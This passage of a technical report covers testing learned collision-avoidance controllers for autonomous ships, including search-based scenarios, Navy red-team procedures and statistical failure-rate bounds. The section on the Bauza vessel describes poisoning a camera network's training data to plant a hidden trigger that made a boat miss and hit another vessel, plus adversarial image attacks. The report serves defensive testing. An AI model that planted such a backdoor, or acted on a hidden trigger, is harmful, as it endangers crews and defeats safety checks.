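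Recorded traffic gives a more realistic mixture of encounters. Testers can extract encounters from AIS records, replace one of the ships in each with own ship, and simulate all of them or a large enough sample. They can then see from the individual results which kinds of encounter the controller handles badly. *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) cites an earlier study that tested a collision-avoidance system on randomly chosen encounters of this kind.

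However, records contain few near collisions, because crews normally avoid them. Simulated ships that replay recorded tracks also can't react to own ship. Records are therefore most useful for choosing realistic starting positions and estimating which disturbances are likely. A search or an attacker then makes the encounters harder.

Porres and colleagues used a neural network to select difficult encounters. Testers supplied ranges for the ships' positions and velocities, and the program generated candidate scenarios. The simulator ran the scenarios that the network predicted would challenge the controller and scored them for collision risk and compliance with the COLREGs. The network then learned from the results. The search ended after 6,000 scenarios, and most of the selected ones were challenging.

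Unlike the ferry's planner and Sitorus and colleagues' set of rules, the system that Porres and colleagues tested was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Their study is therefore direct evidence that testers can automate the search for encounters that are difficult for a learned controller. But a selector that learns from its successes may keep choosing scenarios with the kind of difficulty it found first. Testers can reduce this bias by choosing some scenarios at random and by running several searches from different starting points.

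### From the simulator to the sea

A failure found in simulation may not happen on the water, and simulation may miss failures that would. Cui and colleagues provide some evidence about both this risk and a partial remedy from trials on a 17-ton vessel. In training, they varied the current's main direction and peak strength between episodes. They let its strength fluctuate between 80 and 100 per cent of the peak and added small random disturbances to the current, the sensor readings and the commands.

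They also took two reduced versions of the policy to sea. One had trained without these variations, and on the real vessel its track oscillated rapidly. The other had no memory of earlier observations, so it could not account for how the heavy vessel was already moving. It steered erratically and collided with obstacles (the fixed ones were simulated). The hand-written safety check did not prevent this because it assumed the vessel would move in a straight line at the chosen velocity. The full policy completed its voyages smoothly.

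The oscillating policy had adapted too closely to the simulator's idealised motion, and a search that used the same motion might have found nothing wrong with it. Testers should therefore let the search vary currents, sensor noise and control delays as well as traffic. They should also use a different ship model from the one used in training, if they have one, though the search will still cover only the differences that somebody thought to include.

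The trials are encouraging, but Cui and colleagues show individual tracks and give no success rate at sea. In their simulator, the other ships followed fixed loops at constant speed and never reacted to own ship. A policy could do well in this simulator and still confuse a real officer, who would then respond in a way the simulator never produced.

Testers can replay a suspected failure under more realistic conditions. Porres and colleagues describe a scheme with three levels: simulating every ship, sailing a real own ship among simulated ones, and using only real ships. In the crossing, a real own ship could meet a westbound ship that exists only in its software, so a failure would cause no damage. Replaying failures this way is good for weeding out false alarms, but much less useful for finding failures the simulator missed, because testers don't know which encounters to replay.

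Engineers can also allow for errors in the model when they calculate the robustness value. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) describes a monitor by Krasowski and colleagues that calculates bounds on the value instead of a single number. If the predicted distance in the crossing could be wrong by up to 150 metres, a robustness value of +120 would become a range from −30 to +270, and the tester could no longer count that run as a pass.

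### Too many failures, or none

The 4,493 collisions in the ferry test include repeats of the same weaknesses, because a search that has found one way to cause a collision will often repeat it with small changes. Hjelmeland and colleagues used a clustering program that groups failures whose tracks have a similar shape, even if one unfolds faster than another. Engineers can then examine a few examples from each group. Similar tracks can have different causes, though, especially if a learned policy made the decisions. For the own ship that turns at 2,000 metres, reporting that it fails above 6.3 metres per second would be more useful than counting hundreds of failures at slightly different speeds. Developers can also train a policy on the failures, as in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025).

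A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. In two of the cases Sitorus and colleagues examined, none of the three types of attacker caused a collision, because the other ships were too slow, too far away or on the wrong route to reach own ship. In another case, two of the attackers failed, but the third took a much wider angle, turned sharply and hit own ship. If the testers had used only one of the attackers that failed, they could have counted that case as safe.

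Testers can check the search by running it on a controller with a known weakness. For example, they could modify own ship's policy to ignore a second ship overtaking on its starboard side. A useful search should find this weakness within its normal number of runs. If it doesn't, testers have good reason to doubt the search. Success shows only that the search can detect that kind of weakness, and a learned policy may have others that nobody has thought to plant.

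DNV's prototype test system, developed with the Norwegian defence establishment, reflects this difficulty. *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* calls for a scenario generator that looks for poor performance and eventually also covers enough of the possible scenarios. Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design*, argues that assuring safety requires formal evidence as well as simulation tests. A tester who finds no failures should therefore report which parameters the search varied, over what ranges, how many runs it made and what counted as a failure. The ferry's operator could then see that the search had not looked for the case in which the ferry waits forever in the middle of the canal.

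## Testing with human and learned opponents

A search program varies only the factors that testers specify, but a human opponent can also exploit one they overlooked, such as a vessel's tendency to stop for small boats. Navies have long organised exercises around human opponents, and researchers now train software to act as the opponent.

### How a defence exercise works

The organisers first define who the opponent is, what they want, and what equipment and knowledge they have. A team independent of the developers plays this opponent. The two sides agree in advance on what the team may attack and when everyone must stop. Neutral umpires enforce the rules and decide the outcome of actions the players can only pretend to take, such as sinking a ship. Observers record what happens, and reviewers then assign each weakness to someone who must fix it.

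For the crossing encounter, the stated threat might be a smuggling crew that wants own ship to stop, has an ordinary fishing boat, and knows nothing about own ship's software. A red team that used a fast patrol craft or tampered with the policy's training might find real weaknesses, but it would not learn how own ship responds to such a crew.

The US Navy's cyber survivability tests follow much of this plan. They check whether a system can continue its mission when someone attacks its computers and networks. The *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025), from the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force (OPTEVFOR), describes them as compulsory for every Navy acquisition programme that handles digital data, so they would apply to an autonomous vessel.

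Planning starts at least nine months before the test, and sometimes more than a year before if the system is a whole ship. The planners work out which components the mission depends on and how an attacker could reach them. The vessel's owner or the programme office, which manages the system's development and purchase, can declare a component off-limits. The main accepted reasons are that testing it could disrupt real operations, injure someone, cause permanent damage or harm the surroundings. A shortage of spare parts is not a sufficient reason. The red team may not touch an off-limits component in any way, so the programme office must evaluate it by another method.

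The red team first carries out a cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, with full access to the system and help from the engineers who know it best. The team uses its findings to write storyboards for the adversarial assessment, in which it behaves like a real attacker while the crew operates the system in its normal surroundings. On own ship, for example, the team might discover during the cooperative stage that someone with access to the maintenance network could alter AIS data. In the adversarial stage, the team would alter that data during a crossing, and observers would record whether the crew noticed and how long they took to recover.

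The team does not carry out destructive tests, so the effects it produces may be milder than a real attacker's, and reviewers take this into account. OPTEVFOR defines a deficiency as a weakness, or chain of weaknesses, that would let an attacker affect the mission from a particular starting point. Its severity depends partly on how much access, knowledge and skill the attack requires, and on anything the testers assumed without demonstrating. When the programme office reports that it has corrected a deficiency, the testers decide whether they can confirm this from documents or need to test again.

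The red team is only partly independent. It belongs to OPTEVFOR and is certified by the National Security Agency, but the programme office pays for the test and can put components off-limits. The red team's leader also runs the board that checks the test data, although OPTEVFOR's director must agree to the final conclusions. A neutral umpire would matter more in an exercise with manoeuvring ships, because someone has to judge whether own ship made a mistake or the opponent broke the rules.

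### Rules for testing AI

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational tests of autonomous systems and systems that use AI. Tests of how well these systems survive attack must include data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), evasion (misleading the finished model through its inputs), and attempts to extract information from the model. Testers keep a separate set of test data that the developers never see.

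But the manual, as issued in December 2024, excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures for it mature. It therefore applies to a network trained on labelled pictures to recognise ships, but not to a policy trained by reinforcement learning, like that of Cui and colleagues. Department of Defense (2025) guidance on the developmental testing of autonomous systems, an earlier stage, lists adversarial testing among its methods.

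These documents may soon change. OPTEVFOR's handbook relies on an interim guidebook, and the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, announces an overhaul of testing policy, guidance and manuals. The office has also lost many of its staff. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by GAO, Congress's audit agency, reports that the office's authorised civilian posts for naval warfare fell from 15 in May 2025 to six in June, and had recovered only to eight by January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The Navy still has its own red team, but fewer people outside the Navy can check whether its tests are adequate.

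### Attacking a vessel's camera software

*A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023), from the University of Plymouth, sets out a five-stage checklist called RED-AI. The red team first agrees with the AI's owner on the aims, the team's access, the risks and how it will disclose any weaknesses. It then gathers public and internal information and builds a threat model to focus on plausible attacks.

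In the third stage, the team tries attacks on the AI at each point in its life, from development to decommissioning. Depending on the agreed access, the team may know everything about the model or nothing about its internals. It ranks the attacks by how easy they are, what the attacker would gain and what harm they would do. In the fourth stage, the team writes a report that recommends defences. In the fifth, it tests the system again after the owner has made changes, and repeats this from time to time as new attacks appear.

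Walter and colleagues applied the checklist to Bauza, an experimental uncrewed vessel that measures underwater sound and water conditions for the Royal Navy. An operator ashore normally controls it by satellite. If the connection fails, a program takes over and uses a learned neural network to look for objects in the camera images. Under a fixed rule, the vessel continues its mission if the network detects nothing, and stops and waits for the operator if it detects something.

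The researchers worked in Plymouth Sound, at a NATO exercise in Portugal and in a laboratory. For the more dangerous tests, they installed the same model on a much smaller boat and kept manual control of its throttle.

| Attack | How they tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data poisoned to create a hidden trigger | On the water, with a real trigger | The boat behaved normally until the trigger came into view, then failed to recognise the other vessel and hit it |
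| Small changes to the camera picture | On digital images | Detection confidence fell from 0.82 to below 0.3, the minimum for a detection |
| A printed pattern on the other vessel | Added digitally to an image | The network no longer detected the vessel |
| Stealing a copy of the model | Assessed without an attempt | They judged it unlikely to succeed while the vessel was operating |

The collision is the strongest result because it happened on the water. Ordinary testing can miss a poisoned model like this one, which performed normally on images without the trigger. Walter and colleagues trained a second network to find poisoned images. It found only 71 per cent of them, but 88 per cent of the images it flagged were poisoned, so it would help a developer decide which images to inspect.

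Salt and water droplets on the camera housing made both the attack and the detector less effective, and the position of the sun also mattered. Walter and colleagues had found in earlier tests on real vessels that attacks often work differently outside the laboratory. This makes their evidence on the printed pattern much weaker, because their example is a digitally altered picture. They consider the pattern one of the most likely attacks because an attacker would not need access to the training data. Before they added the pattern, light, rain and waves had reduced the network's confidence in the picture to 0.57.

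They considered the small changes to the camera picture less of a threat because an attacker would have to alter the live video inside the vessel's computer, and anyone with that much access could probably take control more simply. Using the checklist, they also found weaknesses that have little to do with neural networks, such as out-of-date software libraries and poor records of who had changed what. A conventional security test might have found these too.

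It is hard to tell how much the checklist contributed. Walter and colleagues call it highly effective, but they did not compare their results with those of a skilled team working without one, and their published account leaves out the reporting and retesting stages. The attackers were also close to the developers. The attackers' university operates Bauza, and they cite a 2023 work by Barrett, apparently their co-author, as the source for the program they attacked.

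A red team would have to change these attacks before using them on own ship in the crossing. A printed pattern cannot work against a policy that relies on radar and AIS. Poisoning is still possible in principle, but because the policy learned in a simulator, an attacker would have to corrupt the simulator or the reward. The trigger might then be an unusual arrangement of ships instead of a coloured pattern, and a lookout would see nothing suspicious. The result would also be harder to judge, because own ship has several acceptable ways to handle the crossing, while Bauza should stop whenever another vessel is in view.

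### An opponent that learns

A trained opponent provokes failures through its own movements, without tampering with the controller's camera or data feed. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, tested two car-following policies, one trained by imitation learning and the other by reinforcement learning. The target for both was a two-second gap, measured as the distance to the car in front divided by the following car's speed.

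Each policy had already driven for ten simulated hours behind a car following scripts that included emergency manoeuvres. Neither crashed, but the imitation policy kept a larger minimum gap, so it looked safer.

Kuutti and colleagues then replaced the scripts with an opponent trained by reinforcement learning. It controlled the front car's acceleration and received more reward the closer the following car came. The reward at each step was one divided by the gap in seconds, capped at 100. They trained the opponent from scratch five times for each policy in each of four speed ranges. Each run had 2,500 episodes of up to five minutes, for a total of 50,000 episodes per policy.

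| | Imitation policy | Reinforcement-learning policy |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with scripts | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest gap with scripts | 1.74 seconds | 1.11 seconds |
| Collisions with the trained opponent | 11,227 | 16 |

The opponent exploited a flaw in the imitation policy, which sped up whenever the gap was more than two seconds, even if the car in front was already braking. In one training run, the opponent learned to alternate between high and low speeds until the following car was accelerating hard towards it, and then to brake fully. In another, it slowed both cars down, then pulled away, and braked when the other car was speeding to catch up. Each run tended to settle on one method, so testers who train only one opponent may find only one kind of failure.

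The study is good evidence that scripted tests can rank two policies in the wrong order, but weaker evidence that a trained opponent finds failures faster. In the speed range the policies had been trained for, the opponent needed an average of 563 episodes, or about 47 hours of driving, before its first collision with the imitation policy, so ten hours with this opponent would usually have found no collisions either. Kuutti and colleagues did not run the scripts for thousands of hours, so part of the difference may come from the longer testing with the opponent.

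The other policy's 16 collisions also need careful interpretation. All occurred in the two speed ranges that let the front car go faster than it had during the policy's training. In one of these ranges, the first collision came on average after 2,451 of the 2,500 episodes, so a slightly shorter test might have found none.

In a 2026 maritime study, Sitorus and colleagues used an attacker that steered two ships by choosing their waypoints, but its target was a simple set of hand-written rules. Learned opponents face a harder problem at sea than on a straight road because ships can approach from any direction and both crews have duties under the COLREGs.

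### Hostile ships and careless ones

Kuutti and colleagues restricted the front car's speed and acceleration to keep its driving plausible. They also wanted collisions that would be the fault of the car under test, and they criticise an earlier study in which the opponent rammed its target from behind at high speed. At sea, testers must decide whether the opponent is an ordinary ship whose crew makes mistakes or a hostile one, because reasonable limits for one would be wrong for the other.

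Suppose own ship turns 30 degrees to starboard at the start of the crossing, so that the ships would pass 730 metres apart. After 100 seconds, the officer on the westbound ship misjudges the situation and turns 30 degrees to port. If own ship holds its new course, they pass about 270 metres apart. The test is fair because own ship can still recover by turning another 30 degrees to starboard half a minute after the other ship's turn, which increases the passing distance to about 640 metres. To model opponents who make mistakes like this, testers can use AIS records and accident reports to estimate which mistakes crews make and how often. They can then give more weight to likely mistakes, as adaptive stress testing does.

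The same weighting would be wrong for a hostile captain, who might choose a rare manoeuvre because it works. The limits should instead come from the stated threat, including the speed of the opponent's vessel, what the captain knows about own ship's software and whether they can falsify AIS data.

A test can be useless even when the limits on the hostile vessel are realistic. If that vessel can travel at 12 metres per second and turn freely, it can reach own ship within eight minutes whatever own ship does, because own ship travels at only 6 metres per second. Every controller would fail, so testers could not use the collision to judge the policy. The testers would learn more by measuring something the policy can influence, such as how soon it alerts the operator or whether it lets the opponent drive it into shallow water. A hostile captain may also want to delay own ship rather than hit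 it. If own ship always stops for traffic, a small boat can hold it up just by staying in front of it.

Testers can check whether a failure was avoidable by replaying the opponent's movements and searching for a manoeuvre that would have kept the ships at least 500 metres apart. If no such manoeuvre exists, they need not count the failure against the policy. If one does exist, they still need to use judgement, because the search uses the opponent's future movements, which are not available to own ship, and because a real opponent would react to the new manoeuvre.

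### Using these exercises on a learned policy

Independence, a stated threat, agreed rules and a formal review are as useful for a learned policy as for conventional software, because none of them depends on how the controller makes decisions. The Navy's order of testing would also suit a learned policy. In the cooperative stage, testers could train opponents against an exact copy of the policy in simulation. In the adversarial stage, a human crew could try those opponents' most successful manoeuvres on the water and adapt them when the policy responded unexpectedly, with someone ready to take over own ship.

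A few days of trials on the water provide only a small sample. If a policy mishandled one in twenty of the crossings that a red team might stage, a team that staged ten would see no failure about 60 per cent of the time. The sample is also limited to crossings that the crew thinks of and can attempt safely.

The review needs the most change. OPTEVFOR's testers can limit a retest to the deficiencies that the programme office says it has corrected, and they decide whether to look for side effects as well. This suits a new password or a software patch with a known purpose, but a retrained policy needs a wider retest because it may have new failures. OPTEVFOR already has one suitable safeguard, which is that confirming individual corrections does not change a system's overall rating from "Not Cyber Survivable" to survivable.

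OPTEVFOR also allows a programme to skip a new test if the developers have not corrected any deficiencies, no other change has opened a new route for an attacker and no new threats have appeared. For most equipment, engineers can check for new routes by looking at what they changed. But after retraining, they cannot tell from the new weights whether an opponent has a new way to make the policy fail. Testers should therefore treat a retrained policy as a new system, even if nothing else on the vessel has changed.

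## How much testing supports a claimed failure rate

A search or a red team can find crossings in which a policy fails, but a shipowner or regulator also needs to know how often the policy would fail in ordinary traffic. Without failure records like those for hardware, engineers have to estimate this rate from tests, and the amount of testing needed grows quickly as the claimed rate falls.

### From parts to a fault tree

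Engineers use a fault tree to trace an event, such as own ship failing to give way, back to component failures. If any one of several failures would be enough to cause the event (an OR gate), they add the failure probabilities, as long as those probabilities are small. If several parts must all fail (an AND gate), they multiply the probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent.

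Suppose a ship has two radars, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a ten-hour passage. The chance of losing both is one in a million, unless something can disable both at once. If they share a power supply that fails on 10 passages in a million, and the steering gear fails on 20 in a million, adding the three chances gives a total of 31 in a million for the fault tree.

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, sets such figures as requirements. Engineers work out how much a safety function must reduce the risk, and this determines its safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. At level 1, a function that operates continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. The limit is ten times stricter at each further level, so level 3 allows fewer than one per 10 million hours.

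Engineers can use component failure rates to show that hardware meets its failure-rate limit under IEC 61508. Software faults are systematic, so for software the standard calls for more demanding methods of specification, design, review and testing at each higher safety integrity level. Rajabally and Wylie, in *Maritime Autonomy and Safety at Sea*, doubt whether anyone can quantify software failure rates at all. They add that IEC 61508 was meant for simple safety functions and does not cover machine learning.

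If an engineer adds the policy to the fault tree and guesses that it chooses a wrong manoeuvre on one passage in 1,000, the total rises from 31 in a million to 1,031 in a million, and 97 per cent of the result comes from the guess. Some analysts set the software's failure probability to one, which is cautious but gives a good policy and a bad one the same result.

### Rigour in place of a rate

The US military's system-safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), also does not assign software a failure probability, because historical data cannot supply one. It bases the amount of analysis and testing on how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. As in an FMEA, a collision that could kill someone is "catastrophic". For that severity, the standard's five control categories would apply to own ship roughly as follows.

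| Control category | Example on own ship | Criticality index | Required work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | The policy steers and nobody could intervene in time | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | An independent alarm leaves the operator time to take over | 1 | The same |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | An officer must confirm each heading, with several independent safeguards | 2 | The same without the code analysis |
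| 4. Influential | The officer treats the policy's heading as one piece of advice | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | The policy runs only on a training display | 5 | None |

A programme that skips the work for index 1 must record the software's contribution as a high risk. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of that risk.

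Adding an alarm does not reduce the work required for own ship, because categories 1 and 2 have the same index when an accident could be fatal. But part of that work, code review, would reveal little about a learned policy. The code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and the policy's behaviour depends on the trained weights, so a reviewer could approve every line without finding out whether the ship turns in time. Most of the evidence must therefore come from testing, and the standard's matrix does not specify how many tests are enough.

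Edition E is still current. It was first changed in September 2023, in response to a policy on civilian harm. In a briefing also titled *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that edition F would follow only if the group recommended it and a higher council approved. A Department of the Air Force safety supplement dated 1 May 2026, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), still cites edition E.

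*A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, Royal Institution of Naval Architects, 2025) extends the same approach to learned components by combining IEC 61508 with TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions. Its example is a hypothetical collision-avoidance system that uses a deep network to recognise objects in camera images and radar as a second source. Barker and colleagues place the system at Level A1, because it makes decisions automatically, and in Class 2, because existing safety standards are not sufficient alone but developers can supplement them. Class 3 includes reinforcement-learning controllers that keep learning at sea. No accepted method can make these controllers safe enough, so the paper advises against relying on them alone. A policy trained in advance and then left unchanged, like that of Cui and colleagues, falls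 between these examples.

The paper's worked example covers one property, how completely the developers have specified the task. The developers would list the object classes, weather and sea areas that the training images must cover, write labelling rules, and have independent annotators check samples. The paper presents this as a quantitative measure but doesn't specify a number of images or an error rate. The steps are sensible, but two teams could follow all of them and produce networks whose failure rates differed a hundredfold.

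### Numbers for an unattended bridge

The German B ZERO project estimated probabilities of failure for its software. The project aims to let a cargo ship navigate for up to eight hours with the crew on board but nobody on the bridge. In *Quantitative Risk Assessment of a Periodically Unattended Bridge*, Yildiz, Constapel and colleagues (2023) compared this arrangement with a conventional watch. They identified 27 hazardous conditions, built 63 fault trees, and fed the results into event trees, which follow a sequence such as a blackout, another ship on a collision course and a failed takeover.

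The summed probability of a collision was 7.1 in 10 million for the unattended bridge and 12.2 in 10 million for the conventional one. For foundering, the figures were 7.6 and 79.6 in 10,000. In the tree that starts with a blackout, however, a collision was about three times as likely with the unattended bridge, because the blackout also disables the system and the crew learn of the other ship too late.

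These totals depend on how good the inputs are. Yildiz and colleagues took most hardware and human failure rates from the literature, but based the software rates on preliminary tests and expert opinion. They give a failure probability of 2.6 per cent for the collision-avoidance module and 4.8 per cent for human takeover. They do not state whether any module was learned.

They attribute the lower overall risk to the extra barrier, because an accident requires both the system and the crew to fail. If the two failures are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives about 1 in 800. But an encounter that confuses the software may also be hard for an officer called to the bridge at short notice. If the officer failed to take over successfully in half of those encounters, the joint probability would be about 1 in 80. A tenfold error could easily outweigh the unattended bridge's advantage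 in collisions, which is less than twofold.

### Counting clean encounters

Testers can support a rate without knowing anything about the inside of the policy. Suppose it fails in each encounter with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n encounters without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Testers who want 95 per cent confidence look for the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

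(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n.

After n encounters without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The confidence level describes the test procedure. If the true rate were that high or higher, at most one in twenty such tests would finish without a failure.

To claim fewer than one failure in 10,000 encounters, evaluators need about 30,000 encounters without a failure. A ship with ten relevant encounters a day would take about eight years to reach that number. Larsen and colleagues' 300 failure-free episodes support a failure rate below 1 in 100, and only for the narrow range of encounters they tested. Ten failure-free crossings staged by a red team cannot rule out a failure rate of one in four.

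The test can also reject good policies. A policy that fails in 1 in 20,000 encounters comfortably meets the requirement, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing all 30,000 without a failure. The testers could plan from the start to allow one failure, but they would then need about 47,000 encounters.

If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), and the same reasoning gives an upper bound on λ of about 3/T. To claim fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, the limit for integrity level 3, testers need 30 million hours without one. That would take about 3,400 years for one vessel sailing without a break, or nearly three and a half years for a thousand identical vessels.

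The encounter target is much less strict than it may sound. If own ship had one such encounter every ten hours and every failure was dangerous, one failure in 10,000 encounters would mean one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, which narrowly misses level 1.

### What the bound takes for granted

Encounters in the test must occur in the same proportions as in service. Suppose own ship follows the earlier rule of turning at 2,000 metres, which fails against ships faster than 6.3 metres per second. If such ships appear in one in 100,000 test crossings, the rule has a 74 per cent chance of completing 30,000 crossings without a failure. On a route where ferries that fast account for one crossing in 50, it would fail on average once every 50 crossings.

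The encounters must also be independent. Testers might reach 30,000 by making 100 slight variations of each of 300 recorded encounters. If the policy handles all the variations of an encounter in the same way, the testers learn little more than they would from 300 encounters, and can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. Encounters on the same voyage can also be related, because they share the weather and any sensor fault.

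Finally, the policy must stay the same during and after the test. If developers retrain it to correct a failure, they have a new system, and the count has to start again. A fleet whose software is updated every year would need several thousand vessels to complete the test for 10 million hours.

A fast simulator makes it much easier to run enough tests. At the speed Pham and colleagues report, theirs could simulate 30,000 standard crossings in about 20 seconds and 30 million hours of sailing in a little over two days. But a result with no failures would apply only to the simulated sea. If the simulated ships always gave way, for example, the simulator could miss a failure that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 real encounters, and no number of further runs would reveal it. Testers therefore still need trials on the water to check the simulator, even though those trials are far too few to establish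 the failure rate directly.

### Why a search gives no rate

Dong, Huang and colleagues distinguish debug testing, which looks for failures, from assessment testing, which estimates how often failures will happen (*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, 2021). An adversarial search is debug testing, so results such as the ferry's 4,493 collisions do not estimate its accident rate.

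Suppose a search finds 50 failures in 1,000 runs, all involving unusually fast ships. The policy may be unfit for use if one real crossing in 20 involves such a ship, but the owner may reasonably accept it if only one in 10 million does. The search result is the same in both cases. Once testers know how common these encounters are, as with the fast ferries, they can use the failures to estimate a minimum for the real failure rate.

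Importance sampling can turn such a search into an estimate of the rate. The testers choose encounters at random but favour the dangerous ones, and then give each failure a weight that corrects for this. For encounter x, let t(x) be its probability in real traffic and s(x) its probability in the test, and let F(x) be 1 if the policy fails and 0 if it does not. After n runs, the estimate is

(1/n) × [F(x₁) × t(x₁)/s(x₁) + … + F(xₙ) × t(xₙ)/s(xₙ)].

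Suppose fast ships appear in one real crossing out of 1,000, and testers put them in half of their runs. Each failure with a fast ship then has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 1/500. If 50 of 1,000 runs end in such a failure and no others fail, the weighted failures add up to 50/500, or 0.1. Dividing by the 1,000 runs gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 14 per cent of the estimate. Testers would need roughly 530,000 runs to be as precise if they drew encounters directly from real traffic.

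That precision is misleading, though, because the other 500 runs, with slower ships, only rule out a failure rate above about 6 in 1,000. The policy could therefore be failing sixty times as often as estimated, in some kind of encounter with slower ships that the testers did not think to favour. The standard error does not include this possibility because it reflects only the failures that occurred. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with slower ships, the testers would still need about 30,000 runs without a failure. Importance sampling is therefore good for measuring a known weakness but much less useful for showing that a learned policy has no others.

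The estimate can also be too low if the test omits an encounter that occurs at sea, because failures there are not counted. If the test includes an encounter very rarely, a single failure can dominate the estimate. For example, an encounter that makes up 1 per cent of traffic but only one test run in 100,000 has a weight of 1,000, so one such failure in 1,000 runs would put the estimated failure rate at 100 per cent. Errors in the traffic data matter just as much. If fast ships actually appear in one crossing out of 200, the failure rate in the fast-ship example is five times higher.

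Many search programs do not produce the probabilities that the formula requires. A program that always picks the most promising encounter has no s(x) to divide by. An opponent that randomly chooses a new course at every step does have probabilities, but the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at all its steps. With ratios of up to 2, a weight could reach about a trillion over 40 steps.

### Weighting small regions by how often they occur

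Dong and colleagues propose a way of assessing learned classifiers that combines records of real use with intensive local testing. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate from recorded data how often an input falls into each cell, and then sample inputs within the cell to see how often the classifier is wrong. If Opᵢ is the probability of cell i and λᵢ the error rate inside it, the probability of misclassifying the next input is

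λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + Op₃λ₃ + …

A demonstration with points on a square used 62,500 cells. The plain average of the error rates was 0.30 per cent, but the average weighted by input frequency was 0.49 per cent because the errors clustered where inputs were most common.

The method depends on seven assumptions, including that the recorded data represent real use and that the estimates for different cells are independent. Its treatment of cells with no recorded data is especially questionable. It takes the classifier's own majority answer in such a cell as correct, so a classifier that is wrong throughout the cell gets a perfect score there. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the classifier performs very badly in some regions. The assumption may partly explain why the error rate on ordinary test data in the same demonstration was 1.8 per cent, nearly four times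 the method's estimate.

They applied the method to a small underwater inspection vehicle in a simulated wave tank. A learned network recognised six kinds of object, including a pipe and a docking cage, while a conventional controller drove the thrusters. Their hazard analysis and fault tree showed how misclassifying an object could bring the vehicle too close to the equipment it was inspecting. Each image contained 196,608 values, too many to divide into cells, so they compressed each image to eight numbers to estimate how common it was. They then tested small variations of a random sample of images.

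Dong and colleagues compared a normally trained network with one trained on deliberately distorted images. Training on distorted images reduced average precision on the test set from 92 to 85 per cent, but they estimated that this network would misclassify objects less often in use. On a wheeled robot, the same kind of training reduced precision from 99 to 80 per cent, and they warn that such a large loss may make a network less reliable overall. They did not set a failure-rate target for the underwater vehicle. They suggest basing one on the record of human divers and remote operators, but say there may be too little data.

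Testers would have to apply the formula to whole encounters, each run to the end and scored against the 500-metre requirement, because a steering policy has no single correct answer for each observation. The earlier grid of distance, bearing, course and speed would provide 10,000 cells, and AIS records could show how often real encounters fall into each. At 100 runs per cell, the million runs would take about 12 minutes at Pham and colleagues' speed. But real traffic is uneven. If half of all encounters fell evenly into 100 of the cells, those cells would get only 10,000 of the runs, and if all of these were clean, the testers could claim a failure rate below about 3 in 10,000 for that half of the traffic. If they instead drew the million runs in proportion to the traffic and all were clean, they could claim an overall rate below 3 in a million.

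## Correcting failures and limiting their effects

When a relay in own ship's steering gear fails, an engineer replaces it, repeats the test that exposed the fault and closes the row in the worksheet. The repair doesn't change how the pump and the rudder-angle sensor work. If a search finds that the policy turns too late when it encounters fast ships, the developers have no single part to replace. They retrain the network, which can change its behaviour in test encounters it had already passed.

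The hand-written rule to turn at 2,000 metres would be easier to repair than a learned policy. If an engineer raised the distance to 2,850 metres, own ship would pass about 510 metres from a westbound ship travelling at 9 metres per second, and farther from any slower ship on a collision course. A retrained policy might do equally well, but its developers would have to run the encounters to find out.

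### Retesting a retrained policy

Regression testing means repeating old tests after a change. For a policy, engineers should rerun the encounter that the old policy failed, along with many variations of it, since the network may have learned to handle only that one case. They should also rerun every encounter that the old policy passed.

Suppose a retrained policy passes the same 3,000 encounters, drawn from real traffic, that the old policy passed. By the 3/n rule, the developers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the retrained policy fails in fewer than one in 1,000 of the encounters the old one could handle. A ship with ten such encounters a day could still have one of these failures every 100 days.

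Developers also need to keep some encounters out of training. If they train on every failed test, the test suite gradually becomes a training set, and a pass shows only that the policy has learned those cases. Even with a well-maintained suite, they still need to search for failures again each time the policy changes.

### Training on the failures that a search finds

In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues made the search part of training. They simulated two ships on the open sea and used three COLREGs rules, for crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters in which own ship must give way. Under each rule, once an encounter has lasted 60 seconds, own ship must change course by at least 20 degrees within the next 75 seconds and be off its collision course within 150. The ships must also stay 1,800 metres apart. Even an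 immediate 30-degree turn in the standard crossing would fail this requirement, because it leaves only 730 metres.

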